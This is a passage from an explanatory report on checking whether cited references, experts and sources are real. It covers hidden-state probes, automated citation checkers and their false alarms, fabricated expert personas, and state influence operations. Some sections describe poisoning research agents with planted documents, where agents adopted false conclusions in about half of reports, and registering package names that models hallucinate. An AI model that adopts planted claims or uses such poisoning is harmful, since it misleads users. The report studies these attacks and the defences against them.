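The labels make these results hard to interpret. Nearly three-fifths of the references that Naser labelled as invented had match scores between 65 and 79, a range in which nearly all the references checked turned out to be real. So more than half of the "invented" references were probably real works cited with flawed details. The program may have learned mainly to tell accurate references from inaccurate ones.

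A program like this could still help an editor decide which references to look up first, since it takes less than a millisecond per reference. Using it as evidence against an author would be risky. Naser's data cover engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and a rule that treats short author lists as suspicious could unfairly flag history books, which often have a single author.

### Watching for inventions as the model writes

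To predict each token, a model computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, in a series of layers. These may show that the model is guessing even when its text sounds confident. Researchers look for such signs with a *probe*, a small formula trained on examples that people or programs have already labelled. For each token, a simple probe computes:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state at one layer, w and b are the weights and constant the probe learns, and σ converts the result into a probability. The calculation adds almost no computation to generating the text.

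In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as they appeared. They had five open models, including Llama 3.3 70B, write long answers full of specific details. Some prompts were requests for references or involved court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each detail and labelled it as supported or not.

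On Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe had an AUC of 0.87, and small trainable additions to the model raised this to 0.90. *Semantic entropy*, a method related to repeated questioning, samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they vary. Its AUC was 0.71. With the cut-off set so that 10% of supported details were wrongly flagged, the probe with the trainable additions caught 72% of the invented details and semantic entropy caught 39%. These figures cover details of all kinds, so the rates for references alone could be higher or lower.

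The labels were imperfect. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of a sample of 50. When the researchers planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling process found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details.

Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping an answer whenever the probe's score rose too high. On short factual questions, this made the remaining answers more accurate, but meaningfully reducing hallucinations meant losing about half of the correct answers. They conclude that the method isn't ready for practical use. It also isn't designed to catch false links between real things, such as a genuine paper credited with a finding it never made.

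### Tracing errors to particular neurons

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, applied probes specifically to references. Nine open models produced 108,000 references on 50 computer-science topics, and the team checked each field against the OpenAlex index and, in doubtful cases, the web. The author field was wrong most often. The first two references in a list were more reliable than the rest, so a reader without any software can treat a later position in the list as a sign of guessing.

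The team then trained a separate probe for each field on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-32B. The probes reached AUCs of 0.81 to 0.92 on unseen topics, but a probe trained on one field performed near chance on another, with AUCs of 0.46 to 0.59. In this model, the signs of a wrong title apparently differ from those of a wrong author, so a checker would need to check each field separately. The separation was weaker in a Mistral model.

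That seems to conflict with the earlier study, in which a single probe worked. The results probably differ because Obeso and colleagues trained their probe on a mixture of names, dates and citations, which would favour signals that work for all three.

Chen and colleagues also looked for the individual neurons involved. They measured how much each of 1.77 million neurons contributed to its layer's output, then kept those that repeatedly helped predict an error across 20 random subsets of the data. To test whether these neurons cause errors, they switched them off or multiplied their activity by four and had the model write new references. The table gives the share of each field that was correct when they changed the neurons for that field:

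| Field | Neurons found | No change | Switched off | Random neurons off | Activity × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 224 | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Authors | 78 | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
| Year | 129 | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% | 27.7% |
| Journal or conference | 51 | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 31.6% |
| DOI | 30 | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% | 38.1% |

Amplifying the neurons made every field worse, which is good evidence that they affect accuracy. The evidence that switching them off helps is much weaker. Accuracy rose by about six percentage points for titles and authors, hardly changed for DOIs, and fell for the other two fields. Each condition had only about 100 references, so chance could produce differences of that size.

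A wrong field also doesn't prove that a work is invented. The author probe would react to a corrupted reference that lists a real paper with garbled co-authors. The title probe comes closest to testing whether a work exists.

### When models share an invention

Consistency checks assume that fabricated sources vary, but some recur. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) describes one he found as a journal editor. In December 2025, a submission to his journal credited him with a 2021 article, "Education governance and datafication", that he had never written.

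Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises Spennemann's study of a phantom reference usually credited to Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva. Spennemann examined 137 papers and found that the invented references recombined real authors, journals, dates and keywords in predictable ways, with duplicates in nearly 30% of cases. He also had AI write ten essays on datafication and school governance. In those essays, 9.2% of the references were invented, and one exactly matched the most common form of the phantom.

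A model might produce the same phantom reference repeatedly because the topic makes its authors and wording likely, much as GPT-4 kept naming Hillier and Lieberman. A model with web search might also find the reference in a published paper or in a Google Scholar entry like the one Tay described. In both cases, agreement between models would make the phantom reference look real.

Spennemann chose a phantom reference already known to recur, so his study can't show how common the problem is. Topaz and colleagues found that the references that models invented bore little resemblance to the fabricated ones already in print, which suggests that most are not shared. Agreement is probably least reliable on narrow topics with a few prominent authors.

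### Real works that look like guesses

A model may also give inconsistent answers about a real work, because models recall rarely cited works poorly. If someone repeatedly asks who wrote a real local history that has been cited only three times, a model may name a different author each time.

This weakens the claim that model signals can cover works missing from catalogues. Such works are often missing from training data too, or appear there only once or twice. Obeso and colleagues also labelled a detail as invented when the web search found too little information to decide, so a probe trained on their labels may learn to flag obscure facts as invented.

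Model signals are much better suited to checking a model's own output than to checking a bibliography of unknown origin. If a model wrote a reference from memory and can't name the authors consistently, the details are probably wrong, since the model had no other source for them. But if a historian found the work in an archive, the model's uncertainty is almost no evidence of whether the work exists.

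### Who can see the signals

Probes need access to a model's hidden states, which outsiders can read only when a developer releases the model itself. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could run probes on their own products, but a librarian or journal editor could not. An editor also usually doesn't know which model, if any, wrote a reference.

One partial solution is to have an open model read text that another model wrote. Obeso and colleagues tested this with their five models and found that the AUC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a probe scored its own model's text. But the probe then measures what the reading model recognises rather than whether the writing model was guessing. The probes also did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because it included facts that the smaller models hadn't learned. The test included no commercial chatbots, whose answers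 may be even harder for a small open model to judge.

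## Whether a failed lookup proves invention

If a search of three indexes and the open web finds no trace of a cited paper, many checkers would call it invented, because publishing leaves records. A hand check in *GhostCite*'s test of models supports them, as only eight of 400 flagged references turned out to be real. Sceptics reply that in ordinary papers most failed lookups come from the check itself. The software may misread the reference, the database may not hold the work, or a website may block the query.

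These positions can be reconciled because models invented about half of the references in that test, while published papers contain very few invented references. A failed lookup can therefore be strong evidence that a reference is invented when it comes from a chatbot's reading list, but weak evidence when it comes from a journal article.

### From 17% to 0.14%

The sceptics' best evidence is an audit that its author later withdrew and redid. In January 2026, *The 17% Gap* (İlter, 2026) reported on 5,514 citations from 50 survey papers about language models. Software extracted the citations from PDFs, tried their identifiers and searched for their titles. It found no adequate match for 939, or 17.0%, which İlter called "phantoms". İlter argued that this was a lower bound and that the true rate might be 26.7%. The paper's own breakdown already gave reason for doubt, because it attributed 78.5%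 of the phantoms to garbled text and classed only 48 as pure inventions.

In November İlter published *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, a re-audit of the same 50 papers. This time the software read the references from the LaTeX files, the typesetting source that authors upload with their papers. It found 9,012 references, and İlter judged 13 (0.14%) to be fabricated or probably fabricated.

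Most of the original phantoms came from PDF extraction, which often loses the spaces between words. The program looked for DOIs with a pattern that allowed letters, dots and slashes to follow a valid code. When the space after a DOI disappeared, the program treated the next words as part of the DOI and tried to look up the whole string. Of the 154 citations İlter had labelled as having broken links, the program had added text to the identifier in 116 and cut it short in another 33.

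The re-audit traced all 939 phantoms back to the source files:

| What the phantom was | Number |
|---|---|
| A real work, confirmed automatically | 652 |
| A real work with a faulty detail, a non-academic source, or a reference not checked | 42 |
| A reference reviewed by hand and not judged fabricated | 37 |
| No reference at all, probably a piece of a table, caption or broken line | 208 |

None of the 939 references that the January audit flagged was a fabrication. The audit had extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers, which held a third of all the references and nine of the 13 fabrications. İlter could not match the other four fabrications to any extracted citation, so the audit apparently never checked any of the invented references.

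### Why the software still missed most of the inventions

Even with clean text, the re-audit's software flagged only five of the 13 fabrications as suspect, either because it found no match or because the reference's identifier led to a different work. It classed the other eight as partial matches because their titles scored between 50 and 85 out of 100 for similarity to a real title. A real reference can also score in that range if the citing author carelessly shortens the title.

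The scores were high because most of the fabrications were chimeric, combining the name of a real method with a title, authors and a venue that did not belong together. Comparing authors was of limited help, since only four of the 67 references with similar titles but different authors were fabricated.

A correct identifier can make a chimeric reference even more convincing. One of the 13 distorted the details of the paper on Self-Refine, a method in which a language model criticises and revises its own answers, but gave the paper's correct arXiv identifier. Anyone who followed the identifier would reach a genuine paper on the expected subject, and a program that tested only whether the identifier worked would accept the reference.

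It is hard to say exactly where such a reference stops being a fabrication. Another had the correct identifier for a paper by Jing and Rahman on faults in power grids, but a different title and different initials. İlter counted it as a corrupted reference, along with three others whose titles or authors had changed. One of those three credited a *Nature* feature to "Jo, A.", apparently because a program had mistaken part of the illustrator's name, Paweł Jońca, for the author's. Counting all four as fabrications would raise the rate only to 0.19%.

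The re-audit also has weaknesses. İlter made every judgement alone, and 280 of the 326 references reviewed by hand were not searched for individually. Four references remained unresolved. The software accepted a reference once its title closely matched a record, so it may have passed some references with real titles but invented authors. The papers also come from one field and less than five months, and nine of the fabrications were in three papers, so 0.14% is a poor guide to other literature. But none of these problems could bring the rate back to anywhere near 17%.

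### Five tools on 104 references

Other checking software also flags many real works. Badalova and Mayr tested five free tools on the 104 references in three documents. They had checked each reference by hand and found 33 problematic and 71 sound.

| Tool | Problematic references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
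| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

RefChecker caught nearly all the problematic references but also flagged half of the sound ones. HalluCiteChecker raised fewer false alarms mainly because it flagged fewer references of both kinds, so a flag from either tool was equally likely to be right. HalRef flagged 73% of the problematic references and 75% of the sound ones, so its flags carried no useful information in this test.

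Badalova and Mayr's "problematic" category includes invented references, but also those with wrong titles, mismatched authors, faulty DOIs or mistakes about whether a work had been published. Many of these are corrupted references to real works, so the table doesn't show how well the tools detect inventions alone. The researchers blame the tools' errors partly on poor extraction from PDFs, gaps in the databases and limits on automated queries.

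### What a flag is worth

About half of RefChecker's flags were right, but only because a third of the test references were problematic. The share of flags that are right depends on the base rate of problematic references (b), the share of those the tool catches (d) and the share of sound references it wrongly flags (f).

share of flags that are right = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

At İlter's base rate of 0.14%, a set of 10,000 references would contain 14 inventions and 9,986 real works. At the rates in the table, RefChecker would flag nearly all 14 inventions and about 5,060 real works, so only about one flag in 370 would be for an invention. HalluCiteChecker would flag about eight inventions and 2,810 real works, which is almost the same ratio.

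Three documents are too few to estimate these rates precisely. Badalova and Mayr chose documents that contained hallucinated citations, and one document supplied 26 of the 33 problematic references and 39 of the 71 sound ones. References in the same document share a layout, so a program that misreads one will probably misread others. Even if the references were independent, 36 false alarms out of 71 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 39% to 62%.

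The conclusion holds despite this uncertainty, because the tools would need to be far more accurate to change it. At a base rate of 0.14%, a tool that caught every invention could wrongly flag only 14 of the 9,986 real works (0.14%) if half of its flags were to be right. The lowest false-flag rate among the five tools was 28%.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured false alarms on a much larger set of 2,526 references, and its main results come from 1,119 of them. Without any lookup, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 47.6% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 5.0% of the valid ones. The best result, 99.0% caught and 3.7% wrongly flagged, came from bibtex-updater, a program that searched databases and passed only the uncertain cases to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the test, so they treat its score as an upper bound.

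Putting these rates into the formula gives the share of flags that would be right at three base rates:

| Method | 0.14% bad | 2% bad | 50% bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 0.3% | 4% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no lookup | 1.3% | 16% | 90% |
| bibtex-updater with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | 35% | 96% |

Kim and colleagues consider 2% realistic for a conference. The last column is closer to a list that a chatbot wrote from memory. With the best method, a flag on such a list is almost certainly right, but the same flag in İlter's survey papers would be wrong 96% of the time.

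With up to five database lookups per reference, GPT-5.1 caught 96.7% of the bad references, up from 83.7% without lookups, but it also wrongly flagged 47.8% of the valid ones, up from 41.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's false alarms more than tripled. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although real papers are often missing from one database or another. Even without lookups, GPT-5.1 had particular trouble with recent papers, wrongly flagging 75.9% of valid references from 2024 and 2025, most of which were probably too new to be in its training data.

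### What people find when they check the flags

In two audits, human reviewers confirmed less than a third of the flagged references. In *GhostCite*, they confirmed 739 of 2,530 as invalid, or 29%. Of the invalid references, 603 were untraceable and 136 had wrong details. In *Testing Our Foundations*, an audit of computing education research, reviewers confirmed 30 of 464 candidates, or 6.5%.

The percentages partly reflect how widely each team searched. CiteVerifier, the program behind *GhostCite*, searched the open web before it flagged anything, and the researchers removed extraction errors before the hand check. The 1,791 false alarms that remained amount to about 0.08% of the 2.2 million references. The sceptics have to account for this figure, because it suggests that a thorough search can be accurate enough even when invented references are very rare. The figure comes from computer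 science, though, where indexes are unusually complete.

A confirmed flag doesn't always mean the work was invented. One paper cited "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR", which searches of Google Scholar and DBLP did not return. After a long search, the reviewers found a paper by the same authors at the same conference, with a much longer title that spelled out both abbreviations. They counted the reference among the 136 with wrong details.

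"Untraceable" doesn't always mean invented either. The 603 include a 2018 article on detecting hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to computer chips. Google Scholar lists it only as a citation, and its volume and page numbers don't fit the journal. But a consistent group of researchers cites it, and *GhostCite* suggests that it could be an internal or restricted paper. *GhostCite* still counts it as a "ghost citation" because its definition includes works that outsiders can't find.

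The computing education team was stricter, calling a reference hallucinated only if repeated searches failed and it contained demonstrably false details. The team first tried to match 113,588 references from papers published since 2021 to the digital library of the ACM, a large computing publisher. Almost two-thirds had no match, mostly because other publishers had issued the works, so a failed lookup there was very weak evidence of invention. The team then examined two smaller groups: 225 references whose listed authors differed from those in the matching record, and 239 that cited a computing education venue but had no match in either the ACM library or Semantic Scholar.

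Thirteen of the 30 confirmed references matched no publication. The other 17 combined a real title with at least some invented authors, so they were corrupted rather than fabricated. The count is a minimum, because the team did not check most of the unmatched references.

The ACM's records were often wrong. Before settling on the 225, the team examined 828 references with apparent author errors. In 229 of them, the largest group, the published PDF was correct and the ACM's data was faulty, so a program that relied on the database would have counted the error as the author's. In one record, for instance, the surname "Chesñevar" had become "Ches nevar".

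Conference organisers have found the same problem. ICLR (2026), a leading AI conference, reported that its checker had a "significant false positive rate". For example, it flagged papers in other languages that were cited by English translations of their titles. The organisers therefore checked every flagged reference by hand before rejecting a paper. ACL also had experts confirm each flag. Zhao and colleagues' audit was far too large to check by hand, so they subtracted a baseline rate instead.

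### Court cases missing from a free database

Law offers a cleaner test because researchers can collect real citations that they know a database lacks. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gathered briefs that lawyers filed in US federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT. They looked up 27,949 different citations in CourtListener, a free collection of court opinions, and found no match for 2,854, or about 10%. Most of those used numbers assigned by Westlaw or Lexis, the main commercial databases.

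The researchers then planted errors in excerpts from the briefs and asked AI agents to find them. The agents could search CourtListener and the web. The excerpts also contained 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not match, so flagging one of these counted as a false alarm.

| Agent | Genuine but missing citations wrongly flagged | Invented citations caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 100% |
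| Qwen3.6-27B | 62.1% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 58.1% |
| GPT-5 | 25.0% | 100% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 10.9% | 93.5% |

The weaker agents apparently treated absence from CourtListener as proof of invention. GPT-5 kept looking and ran nearly four times as many web searches per excerpt as Gemini. It confirmed 40 of the 132 citations through other sources and left 33 undecided. One of the 132 was *Walters v. Benedict College*, an unpublished 2006 decision with a Westlaw number. CourtListener had no match, but a web search found a document from another federal court that cited the same case with the same number. Google Scholar then returned nothing, which GPT-5 did not count against the case.

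Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, instead searched for each opinion's content, because CourtListener sometimes holds an opinion without its Westlaw number. This cleared many genuine cases but left the number unchecked. That may be partly why Claude Code caught only 83.8% of citations in which the name and number belonged to different cases, while GPT-5 caught them all.

These results fit with the *HALLMARK* finding that lookups raise false alarms. The outcome depends on what an agent does after a search fails. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching, because the agents also differ in ability and Claude Code used its own software. The percentages imply that there were only 31 invented citations, of which Claude Code missed two. These citations were also fairly easy to spot, because Liu and colleagues built them from series of law reports that do not exist, whereas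 a chatbot would more likely name a real series.

How much a failed lookup proves also depends on how complete the database is. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 case citations are invented. If the database lacks 10% of the real cases, the lookup will fail for the 10 invented cases and 99 real ones, so a citation that fails the lookup has about a 9% chance of being invented. If the database lacks only 0.1%, the lookup will fail for the 10 invented cases and about one real one, and the chance rises to about 91%.

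Canada is closer to the second situation. Its free database, CanLII, has generally complete coverage of court decisions since 2001, and Ontario's human rights tribunal has said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". A simple search on CourtListener is not enough to check whether an American case exists.

### What would settle the disagreement

Several shared test sets now let researchers compare tools on the same references. They include *HALLMARK*, the legal excerpts from Liu and colleagues, and the references that Li and colleagues used to test CiteTracer. *CiteAudit* (2026) adds 2,500 hallucinated citations and 3,586 real ones, partly to test whether tools reject too many real references.

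The legal set includes real cases that a free database lacks, but the sets of scholarly references leave out most real works that databases lack. *HALLMARK* accepted a real reference only if at least two databases had its title, and *CiteAudit* drew its real references from a pool that its makers had already verified. Neither can be used to measure how often a tool would wrongly flag a citation to a consultancy report, a translated book or an unindexed thesis. A better test would include several hundred such works, each confirmed from a copy. People who build test sets can also misjudge real papers. Kim and colleagues reclassified 27 papers as real when they audited their own labels.

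Researchers also need to agree on what counts as a hallucination. Some citations refer to a real work but get its details wrong. Kim and colleagues found that counting flags on these citations as false positives changed which tool ranked first.

Tools should also report "not checked" separately from "not found". Databases limit automated queries, and a program that records a refused query as a missing work makes a reference look suspect because of a technical fault. During İlter's re-audit, DBLP could not be used and arXiv's title search stopped partway through. The software labelled a reference "not checked" if a lookup failed and no other source settled the matter. Kim and colleagues propose a similar rule for gaps in database coverage. Under their rule, a tool flags a reference only when several databases lack it or a record contradicts it, and marks it "uncertain" when just one database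 has no match.

Reading references from source files, as İlter recommends wherever they are available, would remove many errors before any search begins. When they are unavailable, auditors should report extraction failures separately and check a sample of flags by hand before publishing a rate. For PDFs, CiteTracer partly addresses the problem by having a model compare the extracted text with an image of the printed reference and correct the text. Li and colleagues added this step because ordinary extraction software drops references, splits authors and titles in the wrong place and occasionally makes up details. Journals and conferences can avoid many of these errors by asking authors for the reference file, but readers usually have only the PDF.

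## Whether an existing source deserves trust

Lookups and retrieval mainly check whether a source exists. When a model invents a source by accident, a search usually finds nothing, because nobody has built a website for it or answers its email. Journalists object that a source can exist without deserving trust, since anyone determined enough can create an authority.

The two sides mostly have different causes of fabrication in mind. GPT-4.1 invented a marketing article for no gain and did nothing afterwards to support the invention. But a company or government that invents an expert has a reason to give her a photograph, a biography and a record of published comments.

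### Manufactured experts

Journalists in a hurry often use services that pass their questions to people who want publicity. *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content* (Waugh, 2026) reports that one such service, Qwoted, has banned hundreds of public-relations agencies, executives and experts. Some appear not to exist, while others use AI to write their answers or comment on subjects outside their field.

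One of the banned profiles belonged to James Allen of Billpin, whom CBS News, the *New York Post*, *Business Insider* and others had featured dozens of times as a finance expert. Qwoted flagged him for repeatedly submitting text that an AI detector marked as machine-written, and for failing Qwoted's verification process. A financial educators' organisation had also questioned the qualifications he claimed. His LinkedIn profile then disappeared, the Billpin site went blank, and he did not reply to Waugh's several requests for proof that he existed.

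The motive is mainly commercial. News articles often link to an expert's company, and links from reputable publications help a website rise in Google's results.

In September, Waugh (2026) described a similar case in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*. "Dr Eleni Nicolaou", supposedly an art therapist from Cyprus, had appeared in the media more than 30 times in recent months, on subjects from sunlight to retirement. She was "expert in residence" for Davincified, a website that sells paint-by-numbers kits. Waugh found no sign of her practice online. Her social media profiles all led back to Davincified, her photograph appeared to be AI-generated, and she did not answer emails or messages. Qwoted removed her from its platform.

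None of this proves that Eleni Nicolaou doesn't exist. A real employee could be using a false name. But an editor can decide whether to quote her as a therapist without settling that. If nobody can confirm her training, she lacks the authority the article would give her, whoever wrote the quotations.

### Fictitious authors and front organisations

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two influence operations that invented authorities for political purposes. The Iranian operation used seven fictitious writers, including "Ervin B. Hoskins" and "Michael Harrison", to place almost 100 articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that roughly a dozen outlets published the articles, while Dmytro Syzov (2026),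 retelling a *Washington Post* story in Ukrainian, gives the number as 20 or more.

According to Mina (2026), in *Iran's Borrowed Faces*, the operators had ChatGPT compare a draft with a publication's submission guidelines, approved its revisions and then asked it for a covering email to the editor. ChatGPT also wrote Harrison's professional biography. An editor who searched for Harrison might have found that biography, earlier articles and accounts on three platforms, all apparently confirming one another.

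One column by Hoskins reached the *Port St. Joe Star*, a Florida weekly, through PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper for years. The publisher trusted PeaceVoice and did not check the author. PeaceVoice did not know about the deception either, and later tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions.

OpenAI exposed the seven authors with evidence that no editor could have seen, namely the operators' Persian instructions and account data that pointed to Iran. But some clues were public. The platforms' information on Hoskins's accounts indicated activity from Iran, although he claimed to be American. According to Syzov, OpenAI's image-checking tool showed that the company's software had made Hoskins's author photograph. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) adds that Harrison's name had already surfaced in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign.

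Every sentence in the columns could have passed a fact-check. As Mina points out, the argument itself might have been legitimate, but the columns misled readers about who was making it. Placing articles also seems to work better than running fake social media accounts. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the placed stories reached a wider audience.

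The Russian operation in the same report is a harder case for journalists. Its operators ran a "Social Research Center" in Latin America, apparently through a fabricated identity, and recruited local people to do research for it. The recruits seem to have worked in good faith, and Antoniuk notes that much of what the centre published was their own original work. A checker who phoned one of them would have reached a real researcher who could explain how she knew what she had written. To detect the deception, the checker would have had to keep asking who controlled the centre until somebody could prove it.

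Another Russian front was much easier to expose. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be based in Israel and listed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts. OpenAI examined 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One copy, an article on migration, carried the name and photograph of Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food chemistry. The original had three authors, including a Kate Hooper, so the operators probably confused the two women.

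Dates and direct contact also exposed the institute. Fortune (2026) found that it listed two scholars who had died before it was founded, and a third expert learned that the site was using her name only when *Fortune* contacted her. Most of the names and articles were real, but the connections between them were false. A lookup that checked only whether a person or text existed would have passed those names and articles.

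### Documents planted for models to find

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, tested whether an invented source could mislead chatbots. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how she and her team made up "bixonimania", an eye condition supposedly linked to computer screens. In early 2024 they published two blog posts about it and uploaded two reports to a preprint server.

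The fabricated reports contained plenty of clues that they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the funders included the Galactic Triad, and the authors thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise. At least one report included an explicit statement that the whole paper was made up.

By April, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. Some answers were to questions that used the invented name, and a search for that name could return little except the team's own material. Other answers brought up the disease when users asked about discoloured eyelids, which is more worrying because those users had never heard of it.

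The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often. It consisted of individual answers from 2024 products, with no comparison group. Web search is at least as likely an explanation as training data, because the chatbots repeated the claims within a few months, which is quick for a model to be trained and released. Osmanovic Thunström, however, presents the experiment as a lesson about training data. Some retellings exaggerate the result. The newsletter aicentral traced a viral claim of 40 million diagnoses to OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions people ask ChatGPT each day.

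Human authors made the same mistake. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India cited the preprints as genuine in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, which later retracted their paper. A bibliographic audit would have passed those references, because the preprints were online under the titles and names cited. Reading the preprints' acknowledgements would have raised doubts.

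Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, measured the problem under controlled conditions. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a specific false conclusion and checked it by hand against authoritative records. A language model then wrote documents supporting that conclusion, imitating papers, news articles, blogs or social media posts from institutions with high, medium or low apparent authority. The researchers kept 5,933 documents and put them only into the agents' search results, not on the public web.

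Researchers tested two open-source research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three language models each. They counted a report as a failure only if it endorsed the planted documents' false conclusion as its own. No reports failed when there were no planted documents, but an average of 54.7% failed when there was one. Adding more documents made little difference, and the failure rate peaked at 61.0% with three.

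The style of the documents mattered, but their position in the search results hardly did. With three documents of high apparent authority, the false conclusion appeared in 61.0% of reports when the documents looked like papers and 37.5% when they looked like social media posts. Lowering the apparent authority of the paper-style documents reduced the rate to 46.2%. The agents evidently responded to signs of authority that anyone can imitate.

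Timing had the largest effect. The rate was 85.5% when the documents arrived just before the agent wrote its report, compared with 40.5% when they were there from the start. Agents that saw the false claim early had more chance to find something that contradicted it.

These rates apply only after a false document has reached the agent. They don't measure how often that happens on the open web, where a planted page competes with other pages. Google's Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one such document and 54% when given three. But the researchers had to supply these documents as local files, and an agent may reasonably trust a file from its user more than a page it found.

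Zhu and colleagues then tried two defences on DeerFlow. The first told DeerFlow to treat whatever it found as unverified until a primary source or independent evidence confirmed it. The second added another agent that searched again and checked the finished report claim by claim.

| Defence | Reports adopting the false conclusion (range across three models) |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction to verify | 37–57% |
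| Second agent checks the report | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Combining the two defences worked best for two of the models. For the third, Intern-S1-Pro, the combination left the rate at 62%, slightly worse than either defence alone. One likely reason is that the second agent searched the same results and could find the planted documents again. Three of these documents supported the same claim under different institutions' names, so an agent could also follow the instruction to seek independent evidence and still be misled.

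The paper also reports that five models with web search had classified every document as misleading. This figure can't serve as a detection rate, because the researchers had revised or discarded any document that even one of the five accepted.

### Invented names that become real

A source can also become real after a model invents it. Programmers install ready-made packages from public libraries, and models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. If models keep inventing the same package name, someone could register it and publish harmful code under it. A programmer who then checked whether the package existed would find it. Someone could do the same with a web address that a chatbot often makes up.

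References can become real in a weaker sense without anyone intending it. Hundreds of authors cited the phantom article in Elsevier's formatting example. Bixonimania now has its own Wikipedia page.

A successful lookup therefore shows only that something exists on the day of the search. The date it first appeared is often more useful. A package registered last week that no established project uses deserves suspicion, even though its name is correct. An article dated 2021 should have left some trace from that year.

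### One expert, five checks

Nicolaou is a good test of the five ways of checking because so much published material supported her. Suppose a writer cites one of the articles that quoted her, and an editor wants to check the source. Waugh's investigation shows what a journalist would find. The other results are predictions based on how the methods work.

| Method | What it would probably find | Result |
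|---|---|---|
| Journalistic source-checking | No practice, no independent record and no reply | Stops her |
| Bibliographic audit | A real article with the right title, author and date | Passes her |
| Attribution checking | An article that contains the advice credited to her | Passes her |
| Retrieval grounding | Working links to well-known publications | Passes her |
| Signals from the model | Inconsistent answers at first, consistent ones later | Flags her, then passes her |

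The bibliographic audit could also include a search for her own publications, but finding none would prove little, since many therapists never publish. Retrieval might even count in her favour, because a search engine could return her more than 30 media appearances.

Signals from the model would depend on when it was trained. A model trained before she appeared could produce only guesses about who she was, but the same would probably be true for a real therapist in a small practice. A model trained on the articles could describe her consistently as Davincified's art therapist.

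A hurried journalist could also accept her as genuine. Her employer's website lists her, and a search for earlier work finds dozens of quotations. She fails verification only when the checker looks for evidence independent of Davincified, such as a clinic's phone number or a former colleague, or insists on a live conversation.

### How much of standing a program can test

People who favour automated checking can accept all this and still argue that much of the evidence that stopped Nicolaou was routine. A program could look for the same evidence, and three kinds seem most useful.

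The first is independence. A program can trace the pages that mention a person back to their origins and count how many don't depend on the person or her employer. For Nicolaou the count would have been close to zero.

Dates are also easy to compare. Anyone who compared them would have caught the Burke Institute's dead experts and seen that the earliest known article by any of the seven Iranian authors appeared only in July 2025.

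Links between a source and a known institution help if the program checks that the institution links to the source, since anyone can claim a connection with a university but few outsiders can get its website to confirm one. A search of Kate Howell's professional pages would have turned up food chemistry and nothing on migration policy.

All three tests would also flag honest people. A young freelancer has no old articles, and a therapist in a village may have no website. The results are therefore a better reason to arrange a call than to conclude that a source is untrustworthy. Fabricators can also adapt by creating personas years in advance or, like the operators of the Social Research Center, by hiring real people. A program is unlikely to discover who secretly funds a research centre, and a reporter may not either.

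To measure how well such tests work, researchers would need a set of experts and institutions that they had confirmed as real or fake by other means. It should include exposed fakes and several hundred real people with little presence online. The programs should search only records from before each exposure, because a search for Nicolaou now finds Waugh's article. The main results would be the share of fakes caught and the share of obscure but real people wrongly flagged.

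Qwoted's hundreds of bans don't show how common manufactured experts are. Calculating a rate would require the number of genuine users, and the bans also include real people who used AI or commented outside their field. Auditing a random sample of experts quoted in the news, with a live call to each, would give a first estimate.

Researchers could repeat the planted-document experiment by Zhu and colleagues with an agent that looks up each institution before using its document. At least some of the institutions seem to be invented, such as the "Global Wealth Dynamics Institute" named as a source in a pilot version. If the lookup brought adoption of the false conclusions close to zero without rejecting small but genuine organisations, that would be strong evidence for automating it. A harder test would give the invented institutions websites, staff and a few years of history.

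## Who should do the checking, and whether penalties work

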